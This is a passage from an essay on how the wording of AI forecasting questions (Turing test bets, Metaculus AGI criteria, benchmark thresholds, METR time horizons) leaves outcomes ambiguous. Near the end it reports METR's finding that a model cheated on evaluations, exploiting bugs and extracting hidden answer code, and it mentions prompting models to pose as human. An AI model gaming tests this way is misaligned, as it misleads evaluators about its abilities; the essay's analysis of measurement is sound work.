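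The rule gives a definite result in every design, so none of this is vagueness. But an organizer who wants the AI to pass, or to fail, can influence the outcome without breaking any rule in the text. The remaining safeguard is the requirement that the test be well designed in the administrators' best judgment.

### The rules of the Long Bet

In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000.

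Kurzweil's procedure has more numbers in it than any of the Metaculus texts. Three judges each interview a computer and three people by text message for two hours apiece, which comes to 24 hours in all. Each judge then declares every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer passes if it convinces at least two judges that it is human and its median rank equals or exceeds those of at least two of the three people. The ranking matters because a judge might declare all four candidates human and still put the computer last.

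Even so, the rules do not specify how many trials the computer has to pass in a session, which consists of at least three, each with its own interviews and votes. If the computer has an even chance of passing each of three independent trials, its probability of passing the session is 7/8 when one success is enough and 1/8 when all three are required. As with the artificial pearls in Wright's example, one more sentence would close the gap.

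The definition of "Human" has become harder to apply over time, which fits Waismann's idea of open texture. It requires judges and competitors to be people whose intelligence has not been enhanced by machines, and it lists the use of an external computer as a kind of enhancement. A reader in 2002 could easily overlook this, but by 2029 the committee may have to decide whether it excludes someone who has worked with chatbots every day for years. A strict reading disqualifies nearly everyone, while a lenient one only stops people from consulting a computer during the interviews.

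A committee of three chooses the judges and the human competitors, writes their instructions and takes measures against cheating. Kurzweil and Kapor each supply one member, and those two choose the third. The general rules can change if they prove unfair, unworkable, inconsistent with one another or inconsistent with Turing's intent of "determining human-level intelligence in a machine". Those with the power to amend the rules could therefore change even the two hours, the three judges and the medians if they decide that these conflict with that much vaguer purpose.

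The Long Bet is unusually clear that only sessions run under its own procedure count, so someone else's experiment can't become a borderline case. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil did not accept the claim, and he expected a long period of dubious ones.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

Jones and Bergen (2025) made a much stronger claim in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system in a split screen for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of 4.2 minutes and eight messages.

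The language models were tested with two prompts. The basic prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also included the game's instructions and some recent news. The persona prompt also told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With the persona, interrogators chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, over the real person in 73 per cent of games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56 per cent. With only the basic prompt, the figures were 36 and 38 per cent. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 per cent of its games.

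Jones and Bergen published the work, with a longer replication, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). In the replication, 205 Prolific workers played 396 15-minute games, with a median of 44 messages per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they tested GPT-5 instead. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games with the persona prompt, LLaMa won 56 per cent and ELIZA won 17 per cent (Dolan, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, 2026).

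Jones and Bergen count a model as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent, so a model can pass partly because the study was small. Against Prolific workers, GPT-4.5 with the basic prompt won 32 of 76 games, or 42 per cent, which is not significantly below chance. The same rate over 760 games would have been significantly below chance. Jones and Bergen partly guard against this by checking that interrogators can spot ELIZA, and by testing separately whether a model does significantly better than 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 with the persona did so in both groups of participants.

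If passing means being indistinguishable from a person, GPT-4.5's win rate of 73 per cent is also too high, and 50 per cent would be a better result. An interrogator who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have been right 73 per cent of the time, so the interrogators were picking up a real difference between the model and people and misreading it. The higher rate is better only if passing means fooling judges, which is what the pass rules in question 11861 and the Long Bet reward.

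### The experiments under each text

| Text | What the experiments satisfy | What they fail | What is doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 3479 | GPT-4.5 fooled more than half the judges | Nothing beyond doubt | "Reliably"; whether the test was "of the type" |
| Question 5121 | The AI beat the person in most games | Two hours | "Sufficiently similar"; good design |
| Question 11861 | The pass mark | Experts only; two hours with each judge | Whether everyone did their best; two hours in all |
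| Long Bet | Text-only chat | The committee; three human competitors; two-hour interviews | Nothing |

Which experiments are of the right type for question 3479 depends largely on which year's Loebner contest rules apply. In 2008 and 2009, judges had five minutes to talk with a program and a person simultaneously, and by that standard the original experiments were. By the rules from 2010 onward, even the 15-minute games were too short. It is also unclear what type of judge is required. The post on the silver medal assumes expert judges, but the contest used journalists, a barrister and a television presenter as well as professors of computing.

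Whether "reliably" applies is doubtful for a different reason. LLaMa with the persona prompt won 65 per cent of its games against Prolific workers and 45 per cent against undergraduates, so whether it wins more often than not depends on the judges. GPT-4.5 won more than half its games with both groups, but only with the persona prompt. It is unclear whether GPT-4.5 itself passed, or only GPT-4.5 together with a page of instructions for playing a persona. This is the problem of rewritten instructions from the previous section, arising in a real experiment.

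Question 3479 also describes its conditions as easy for a typical college-educated person, but the undergraduates who competed against GPT-4.5 with the persona convinced the interrogator that they were human in only 31 per cent of games. Taken literally, the description no longer fits the test, because one player can win only if the other loses. A resolver would probably ignore the description, but that would also be a choice about how to interpret the question.

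I don't think the similarity clause in question 5121 covers these experiments. Fifteen minutes is an eighth of the required time, and five minutes is a twenty-fourth. An hour-long test with determined judges would be harder to rule on, and the wording wouldn't settle whether it counts.

Question 11861 is the clearest No of the three, because the criteria require experts throughout and the participants were ordinary undergraduates and online workers. Had they been experts, the ambiguity about length would have mattered, because GPT-4.5 with the persona talked with judges for many hours in total (254 games of about four minutes each) but with no single judge for more than five minutes.

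It is less certain whether the interrogators did their best to expose the AI. In the original experiments, 61 per cent of games included small talk on topics such as jobs and daily activities. Interrogators were most accurate when they wrote something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few did. The rest may have been trying hard without knowing what works. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between interrogators' accuracy and how much they said they knew about language models. This is only weak evidence about whether experts would do better, since the researchers did not set out to recruit any.

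A later test in Finland comes no closer to meeting the stricter criteria. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Turing test in Finnish from May 2026, which 36 participants completed. Judges saw the person's answer and the model's answer side by side for at least three rounds before giving a verdict. Because the minimum is set in rounds, a resolver would need to find out how long the sessions took to compare them with "two consecutive hours", though three rounds would not normally take that long. According to its title, a language model passed the Turing test in Finland, which is true in the paper's sense of "passed" but implies nothing about question 11861.

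### How traders read the criteria, and where the questions stand

Traders have argued about the same experiments on Manifold's *AGI When?*, a market on the year in which an AI system will exist that can pass a "high quality" adversarial Turing test. The market lists Barnett's question and the Long Bet as proposed criteria, and its own criteria are still a draft. When a trader posted Jones and Bergen's preprint, another replied that five minutes fell short of the required two hours but was strong evidence that AI could pass the full test already or very soon. A third called it a great paper but certainly not a high-quality Turing test. A fourth thought that "high quality" meant expert judges, hours for each interview and human competitors with doctorates in science or engineering. Neither Barnett's question nor the Long Bet requires doctorates.

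These traders agreed that the experiment had not resolved the market but disagreed about what would. The word "capable" makes the question harder to settle, because a system might be capable of passing a test that nobody has held. One trader argued that developers would never train an AI to lie as well as the test requires, so Kurzweil should lose under the bet's literal terms. Jones and Bergen's results count against the idea that an AI would need such training, since a prompt was enough to make existing models convincing for 15 minutes. Their experiments did not test whether a prompt would be enough for two hours.

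Apart from question 8025, none of these questions appears to have resolved by December 2026. In July 2026, Metaculus still listed forecast dates for questions 3479 and 5121. Question 11861 was open in October 2025, with a median forecast of 10 May 2029, and can stay open until 2100. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), which follows the Long Bet, stood at 85 per cent in September 2025 and runs to the end of 2029. The Manifold market was still trading in May 2026. Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed by December 2024, with 791 forecasters and a community prediction of 60 per cent, but had not yet been resolved.

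## What the wording of robotics and single-system criteria leaves open

Metaculus questions 3479 and 5121 each require a single system to meet four conditions, one of which is the Turing test. In question 5121, which asks about general AI rather than "weakly general" AI, the other conditions are question-answering and coding benchmarks and a robot that can build a model car.

### The model car

Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* preserves the text of question 5121 as it stood in March 2026. The system needs "general robotic capabilities" of the type that can satisfactorily assemble a one-eighth scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a 1979 Formula One car. It must do so "autonomously, when equipped with appropriate actuators and when given human-readable instructions". An equivalent kit or a "sufficiently similar demonstration" also counts, and one demonstration is enough.

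The kit is a real product. Scalemates' *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979* lists a 2014 release and three successive sellers, DeAgostini, Centauria and Agora Models. The question specifies a "circa-2021" kit, which is vague, but the vagueness doesn't matter if every edition makes the same car. The builder starts by gluing brackets to the front spoiler in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 01* and has reached stage 103 by Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 12*.

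Suppose a robot builds a car in 100 stages but fits one part upside down, and corrects it only after an engineer points out the mistake. Some readers would say that it did not build the car autonomously, while others would say that one remark in 100 stages is close enough. This is a likely outcome for a good robot. If it has a 99 per cent chance of completing each stage without help, and the stages are independent, its chance of finishing the car unaided is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. It would need help exactly once in another 37 per cent of builds. At 95 per cent per stage, fewer than one build in 100 would need no help.

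The kind of help matters too. A robot that drops a screw and picks it up again has had no help. If a bystander hands the screw back, most people would probably still call the build autonomous. An operator who takes over the arms by remote control for a whole stage has built part of the car.

Because one demonstration is enough, a developer can avoid some of these doubts by trying again. The robot with a 99 per cent success rate per stage has about a 75 per cent chance of completing at least one unaided build in three attempts. The criteria set no minimum success rate, so the developer could then publish only that build.

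Actuators are the motors, arms and hands that carry out the software's commands. Two arms with general-purpose grippers are plainly appropriate. But a developer could make a workbench with a molded cradle for each part, so that the arms only had to press down. The workbench would then do much of the finding and turning of parts, which the software is presumably supposed to do. Fingertips shaped to hold this kit's screws are a doubtful case, because they make the task easier without doing most of it.

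"Human-readable instructions" is ambiguous. The kit's illustrated booklets qualify under any interpretation. An engineer might instead write several thousand lines such as "lower the left gripper by four millimeters", which a person can read much as they can read computer code. These lines qualify if the phrase means instructions that people are able to read, but not if it means the kind people normally follow.

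The criteria also leave unclear whether a robot trained on this particular kit would qualify. Suppose operators steer a robot through 500 builds of the Ferrari, the developer trains its software on the recordings, and the robot then builds the next car unaided but can't build anything else. It would hardly have "general robotic capabilities". But under the criteria, a single demonstration of "this ability" is enough, and that phrase could mean either the general ability or the ability to build the car. The word "general" suggests that the car was meant as evidence of something broader. Yet the clause places no limit on training, so a resolver who disqualified the robot would have to rely on that one word. A robot trained on five builds of the Ferrari, or on 500 builds of other model cars, would be harder to classify.

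A car that loses a wheel when lifted is not satisfactorily assembled. Smaller faults are harder to judge. Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 02* warns builders not to press on a mesh that could deform, and notes that the holes in the engine's trumpets may need slight adjustment. A car with a dented mesh and a smear of glue might satisfy a beginner but not a collector, and the question doesn't specify whose standard applies. Some differences between finished cars should not matter, however. Weathering, which gives new parts a used look, is optional in the same booklet, and stage 103 offers a larger rear wing as an alternative to the standard one.

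Another maker's one-eighth scale racing car with about as many assembly stages should count as equivalent, but a toy that snaps together from 30 pieces should not. A kit of the same size with a ready-made engine and only 60 stages is doubtful. Counting stages won't always settle the matter, because a kit with fewer parts may need finer work.

The phrase "sufficiently similar demonstration" allows departures in how the robot shows its ability, as well as in what it builds. It might cover a robot that assembles everything except the bodywork, or one that starts with the small parts already sorted. A resolver might accept a robot that builds the 60-stage kit or one that leaves off the bodywork, but the criteria don't specify whether she can accept one that does both. If she can always accept one more small departure, she will eventually have to accept the snap-together toy.

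A video of the finished car would settle few of these points. The resolver would also need to know what people did during the build, what the developer trained the software on and how much of the equipment was made for this kit. The criteria don't require the number of failed attempts, but it would help her judge whether the robot has a general ability or succeeded once by luck.

### One software system

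Both questions require "a single unified software system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies question 5121, includes the paragraph that explains "unified". The system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on a question-answering task, or report its progress and identify objects while it assembles the car. This requirement is meant to exclude systems "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above".

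Whether a system that passes work to several models counts as unified depends on what those models do. Suppose a program called a router sends easy requests to a fast general model and hard ones to a slower general model. Neither model is specialized for tasks like those in the question, so the arrangement should count. Now suppose the router sends conversations to a chatbot and the Ferrari task to a network that can only build model cars. The question's author wanted to exclude this kind of system. Yet the chatbot could read the other network's log and report on the car's progress, so the system might do everything in the list of examples and still be cobbled together.

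A robot could plausibly fall between these cases if one model read the booklet and planned the work, while another, trained on many kinds of manual tasks, turned the plan into movements. The second model would specialize in movement but not in model cars. The criteria don't specify how broadly to describe the task, so it is unclear whether this model would count as specializing in "tasks like the above".

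Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, raises a similar question. If a developer fine-tunes one model on all four conditions together, the result is a single model, and the text doesn't forbid training for the test. But the paragraph also calls for a system "applicable to many problems", and a model that can do little beyond these four things may not qualify. If the developer makes four copies and fine-tunes each for a different condition, no copy meets all four, and selling them under one name doesn't make them a single system. A harder case is one shared model with a different small set of trained parameters added for each task.

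The demonstrations can also happen at different times. If a model passes the Turing test one year and an updated product with the same name builds the car the next, the resolver again has to decide how much a system can change and still count as the same system.

The same requirement appears outside Metaculus, in a question from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, describes the question as being about when the first "unified AI system" would meet four criteria. These are the Turing test and the two kinds of benchmark from question 5121, plus the video game from question 3479 in place of the model car. The median forecast was 2060 among superforecasters, who had good records on shorter-run questions, and 2046 among experts. The two groups disagreed about AI more than about any other topic, so most of the 14-year gap is probably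 a real difference of opinion, though any difference in how they understood "unified" would also have affected it.

### Montezuma's Revenge and the SAT

In the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player explores an underground maze of rooms. Metaculus question 3479 requires a system to learn the game and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play, using only visual inputs and the standard controls.

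The 100 hours could refer to time in the game or time on the clock. In September 2026, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play through *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game. As Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* explains, the game stayed paused while the model thought and resumed when it sent a sequence of moves. The full recordings last about 24 hours, or about two without the pauses. At that pace, a system that needed 20 hours of game time to play *Montezuma's Revenge* would take about 240 hours in all, so it would meet the limit only if the limit refers to game time. "Equivalent" and "real-time play" both suggest that it does, since a person playing at normal speed would experience 20 hours.

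If someone repeated the *Portal* run's setup with the Atari game, it would fail a different part of the clause. The software gave Astra the player character's position as well as screenshots, so the model did not rely on visual inputs alone. The pausing tool also makes it doubtful whether Astra used the standard controls. CozyBlaze says not to treat the run as a benchmark.

The word "learn" is harder to apply to a language model than to a program that starts out knowing nothing about the game. A language model may have been trained on complete walkthroughs before it first plays, and the clause limits only hours of play. The criteria also leave open whether the system must visit all 24 rooms in one game or may combine rooms from different games. If it may combine them, a system that never reaches more than twelve rooms in one game could still pass by taking different routes.

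The mathematics condition uses the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The system must work from images of the exam pages and reach the 75th percentile of that year's human students, which was a score of 600 in 2016. It must also have had "less than ten SAT exams" in its training data. An outsider can test the system on an exam, but can't count the exams in its training data if the developer keeps that data private. Even the developer may not know the number, because exam questions appear on tutoring sites and forums as well as in complete papers.

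Most of this uncertainty comes from missing information, which Howard's clairvoyant could find by searching all the training data. But she would still need to know what counts as an exam being in the data. Suppose the data contain a quarter of the questions from each of 36 exams. The count is zero if only complete exams count, nine if the parts are added together, and 36 if any part of an exam counts as that exam. The system passes with the first two counts and fails with the third.

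The clause also permits other mathematics problems as long as they are "arguably distinct from SAT exams". The word "arguably" favors the developer, who may use a set of practice problems even if it is borderline whether they are distinct from the SAT, because one can then argue that they are. The remaining doubt is about which problems are so close to the SAT that nobody could reasonably call them distinct. In the notation of the philosophical section, with φ for "these problems are distinct", the clause permits everything except D¬φ, so any borderline cases it leaves are second-order.

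The March 2023 copy of Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) still includes the limit of ten exams. Some later quotations of the clause leave the limit out, so Metaculus may have removed it. Removing it would make the question easier to resolve, but some systems that fail under the older text would then pass. Forecasters who had chosen a late date because of the limit would lose points unless they noticed the change.

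### Four conditions at once

Joining conditions with "and" can create doubt even when each condition is fairly clear. Suppose a system has probability p of clearly meeting each condition and probability q of being a doubtful case, and otherwise clearly fails. If there are n independent conditions, the system avoids clear failure on all of them with probability (p + q)ⁿ and clearly meets all of them with probability pⁿ. The overall answer is doubtful in the remaining cases, with probability

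(p + q)ⁿ − pⁿ.

Suppose there are four conditions, each with a 20 per cent chance (q) of being doubtful. A weak system that clearly meets each condition 30 per cent of the time, and clearly fails it half the time, has only about a 5 per cent chance of being doubtful overall. If it clearly meets each one 60 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 28 per cent. At 80 per cent, when it never clearly fails, the chance is 59 per cent, almost three times as high as for a single condition. The conditions in real questions are not independent, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a resolver will have few hard decisions to make while AI systems are weak and many more when a system comes close to passing.

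A weak system is fairly easy to judge because question 3479 requires a system to meet every criterion, so one clear failure is enough to rule it out. A system that clearly can't play the video game fails however a resolver interprets "satisfactorily" or "reliably". One trader used this reasoning in Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market based on that question. He staked 500 units of play money on No, citing only the *Montezuma's Revenge* and "unified system" requirements, so he didn't need an opinion about the Turing test. The market also required industry experts to agree that a system had met the criteria, and another user refused to bet on those terms because he considered such experts biased.

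Question 5121, like question 3479, accepts a credible statement by the developers in place of a test, so an untested condition does not rule a system out as a clear failure would. A company could announce that its system was able to build the Ferrari without having tested it on the kit. If the resolver later accepted the announcement, the resolution date would be the day on which someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, which could be months before anyone checked them.

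The result of the vote by the author and two experts, which question 5121 allows even without a prior dispute, can depend on whether they vote on the four conditions separately or together. Suppose one member thinks the system failed only the Turing test, another thinks it failed only the robotics condition, and the third thinks it met all four. If they vote on each condition separately, every condition gets at least two votes and the question resolves Yes. If they vote once on whether the system met all four, two of them vote No. Question 3479 calls for a ruling on whether the system "satisfies the resolution criteria", which suggests a single vote. Question 5121 specifies only "judgement by a majority vote", so the committee would have to choose a procedure.

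## Numerical thresholds and the measurements behind them

Besides the Turing test and the model car, Metaculus question 5121 requires a system to score at least 90 per cent on two benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A threshold on one still leaves room for judgement, because somebody has to run the test and decide which attempts count, and those decisions can change a score a great deal.

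### The 90 per cent clauses in question 5121

Dan Hendrycks and other AI researchers built both benchmarks. The question-answering benchmark, usually called MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. A system must score at least 75 per cent in every subject and average at least 90 per cent across all of them. On the coding benchmark, APPS, it must reach a "top-1 strict accuracy" of at least 90.0 per cent on interview-level problems. "Strict" means that a program earns credit only if it passes every test for its problem. "Top-1" means that only one program is generated and scored for each problem, rather than the best of several.

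The mean score on MMLU can be either the average of the subject scores or the percentage of all questions answered correctly. Suppose one large subject supplies 11 per cent of the questions, and a system gets 80 per cent in that subject and 91 per cent in each of the other 56. The average of its subject scores is 90.8 per cent, but it has answered only 89.8 per cent of all the questions correctly. "Across all tasks" suggests the average of subject scores, but a developer that publishes a single figure may have calculated the other one. If the developer doesn't say which it used, the resolver has to interpret the ambiguous clause without knowing how the figure was calculated.

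Benchmarks can also have mistakes in their answer keys. If the key is wrong for 30 per cent of the questions in one subject, a system that knows every answer will score about 70 per cent there and miss the 75 per cent minimum. The score understates what the system knows, which is a measurement error, but the resolution is still clear as long as everyone takes "accuracy" to mean agreement with the key.

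Rounding can decide whether a result on APPS meets the 90 per cent threshold. A system that solves 2,699 of 3,000 problems has an accuracy of 89.97 per cent, which is below the threshold, but a report that rounds to one decimal place would give it as 90.0 per cent.

What counts as one attempt is less clear. If a model writes a correct program 60 per cent of the time, the probability that at least one of three independent attempts is correct is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. The clause rules out a tester who grades all three and keeps the best. But many coding systems now write a draft, run it and rewrite it before submitting anything. A system that writes three drafts, tests them itself and always recognizes a correct one would also score about 94 per cent, with one submission per problem. Whether the clause allows this depends on whether drafts count as outputs. When APPS appeared in 2021,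 testers usually asked a model for a finished program, so the question's author had little reason to draw the distinction. This open texture has since become an ambiguity, which one more sentence in the criteria would remove.

### One model, two harnesses

The software that lets a model run its drafts is part of the harness, which provides the model's tools and memory and sets its number of attempts during a test. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long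 conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

Astra's two scores also come from different reasoning settings, 62.7 at maximum effort and 99.9 at high effort, which is two settings lower. At maximum effort, Astra scored 98.6 with the Provider Adapter, so nearly all of the gap comes from the harness. With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, it still scored 96.7.

Suppose a forecasting question is whether any system will score above 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 before 2027. Astra passes that threshold at every effort setting with the Provider Adapter and at none with the Standard harness. If the threshold were 60 per cent, the question would resolve Yes with the Standard harness only at maximum effort, since the next setting down scored 59.3 per cent. At 99 per cent, it would resolve Yes with the Provider Adapter only at high effort. A question author who names the harness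 may therefore also have to specify the effort setting, or say that the best result at any setting counts.

This case is ambiguous, but the author could resolve it by saying which harness she meant, since each is a definite procedure with a definite result. Naming ARC Prize as the source isn't enough, because its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results from both. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers on equal terms and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. An author interested in AGI therefore has a reason to choose that harness, while one who wants to know what customers can do with the product has a reason to choose the other.

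Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology site TNW, traces a comparison that spread widely in the press, including in TNW's own coverage. The comparison set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside the 7.8 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. If a question had asked whether OpenAI's next model would score at least ten times as high as Sol, the mixed comparison would give a ratio of 12.8 and a Yes, while the like-for-like ratio of 8.0 would give a No.

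Whether a result counts as the model's own becomes less clear as the harness contributes more. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run its own code. In one maze game, it built separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where patrols would move. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A model that keeps notes is clearly still what is being tested, while one that calls a maze solver an engineer wrote for that game clearly has outside help. A solver the model wrote for itself falls between these cases, as does a general search program that comes with the harness.

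### Faulty problems and corrected tests

Even with a fixed harness, a benchmark's tasks may change. FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems run by the research organization Epoch AI. Each problem in its hardest part, Tier 4, can take a specialist several days. In May 2026, Epoch announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, it released a second version. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 per cent of the original 350. In Tier 4 alone, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

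Suppose a question has a threshold of 90 per cent on Tier 4, and a system solves 42 of the original 50 problems, or 84 per cent. If the seven problems that Epoch removed were among the eight the system missed, and the corrections made no difference to its answers, it would score 42 out of 43, or 98 per cent, on the new version and cross the threshold without having improved.

Before FrontierMath was revised, a correct answer could be marked wrong because the problem itself was faulty. The revision reduced this measurement error by changing the test. A forecasting question that names only "FrontierMath" is therefore ambiguous between the versions, or it may mean whichever version is current at the deadline.

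Specifying a benchmark version does not fully fix the score, because Epoch also corrected problems within the first version. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch regraded the stored answers, and five configurations of OpenAI's models gained a correct answer. The other was in the problem statement, and Epoch retested only the models that had scored over 10 per cent on Tier 4. Each problem is worth about two percentage points, which is enough to reverse a close resolution. The criteria therefore need to specify whether later corrections to a score count.

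The procedure's time limit is also imprecise. A model submits its answer as a short program, which may run for at most 30 seconds on "typical commodity hardware for the year". A program could finish in 29 seconds on one typical machine and need 31 on another. Most answers are probably far from the limit, so this should seldom affect a score.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, reports that the revision raised scores across the board but left the models' rankings broadly similar. The revision would therefore probably have been less likely to change the answer to a question about which model leads than to one with a fixed score threshold, unless the leading models' scores were close.

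Coding benchmarks have similar faults. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, which ask a model to fix problems in real software, and found many broken tasks. A broken task might reject a correct repair because its tests check for a detail that the instructions never mention. Suppose 15 tasks in 100 reject every repair except the one the original programmers made. A system that reasons from the instructions alone can then score at most about 85 per cent, while a system that saw the original repairs in its training data can reproduce them and score higher. A question with a threshold of 90 per cent would resolve Yes only for a system that had memorized some of the answers. The ruling would be easy to make, but it would mislead anyone who read it as evidence of programming skill.

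### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reports a model's time horizon in hours instead of a percentage score. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Length is the time a human expert needs for the task, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

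METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. If t is the expert's time, h the horizon and b the steepness of the curve, the predicted chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

which is one half when t equals h. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the horizon lies where METR has little data, and its value depends heavily on b. Suppose the curve puts a model's success rate at 70 per cent on eight-hour tasks. Solving the equation for h gives 8 × (7/3)^(1/b). With b = 1 the horizon is about 19 hours, and with b = 0.6 it is about 33 hours.

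To improve its data on long tasks, METR enlarged the test suite from 170 tasks to 228 in the current version, announced in January, and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Even so, its estimate of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy" and stressed that he was not exaggerating (quoted in Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

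The choice of statistical method adds further uncertainty. A March post by METR (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. Correcting it reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. A horizon of 28 hours could have dropped to 22.4 hours with no change in the model, the tasks or the runs.

In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any other public model tested on METR's usual harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40. Leaving the runs out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13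 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

### A question with a 24-hour threshold

Suppose a forecasting question had been "Will METR report a 50% time horizon above 24 hours by 30 June 2026?" It would have been a reasonable question. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80 per cent chance of it exceeding 15 hours and a 20 per cent chance of it exceeding 40. The record at the time was about five hours.

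METR's evaluation of Sol is dated 26 June, four days before the deadline. If cheating runs count as failures, Sol's horizon is 11.3 hours, below the 24-hour threshold. If they are excluded or count as successes, Sol meets the threshold. No other model settles the question. In May, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which leaves open whether it exceeds 24. The update log in a September copy of METR's time-horizon page has no later entry.

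Since METR published all three figures for Sol, the answer depends on the word "report". The answer is Yes if publishing an estimate of 71 hours counts as reporting it, and No if METR has to present the figure as its measurement. The stricter reading is more natural, because METR's standard rule gives 11.3 hours and METR disowns the higher figures, but the question's wording doesn't require it. On 27 June, a forecaster who had read everything relevant could still have been unsure of the outcome. If she thought the resolver had a one-in-four chance of accepting the 71 hours, she should have forecast 25 per cent.

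A careful author could have added a clause to settle the matter. The table applies each clause to Sol's results separately.

| Added clause | Figure for Sol that it selects | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs count as failures | 11.3 hours | No |
| Cheating runs are left out | 71 hours | Yes |
| Cheating runs count as successes | Over 270 hours | Yes |
| Any estimate that METR publishes counts | 71 and over 270 hours | Yes |
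| METR's standard method applies | 11.3 hours | No |
| The figure must appear on METR's time-horizon page by the deadline | None | No |
| The standard interval must lie wholly above 24 hours | 5 hours, its lower end | No |
| METR must consider the measurement robust | None | No |

All of these clauses give an answer, but they change what the question is about. Suppose the whole interval must lie above 24 hours. For both Opus 4.6 and Sol, the estimate is about 2.26 times the lower end of the interval. At that ratio, the question would test whether a model's estimate exceeds about 54 hours, although its author wanted to know about 24.

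The robustness clause makes the question depend on METR's plans. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Any figure above 24 hours would fall in that range, so a Yes would almost certainly have required METR to build and run a harder set of tasks by June. A forecaster would have had to estimate how fast METR works as well as how fast AI is improving.

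Counting cheating runs as failures resolves the ambiguity about Sol's score but relies on a vague distinction. A model that extracts the hidden answer is clearly cheating. It is less clear whether a model is cheating when it finds a test file in its working folder that the instructions don't mention, and reads it. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. It also notes that the prompts and exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The 11.3-hour estimate therefore depends on many small judgments about individual runs. The resolver can adopt METR's verdicts without repeating those judgments, but different reviewers might have produced a different number.

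The question doesn't say which kind of task the horizon must concern, but this omission turns out to be harmless. In a note, METR (2026) reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. A resolver would not need to decide whether they count, because a much lower horizon can't turn a No into a Yes. METR also says that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best. Models at 23 and 25 hours would differ by less than 10 per cent, yet they would resolve the question differently.

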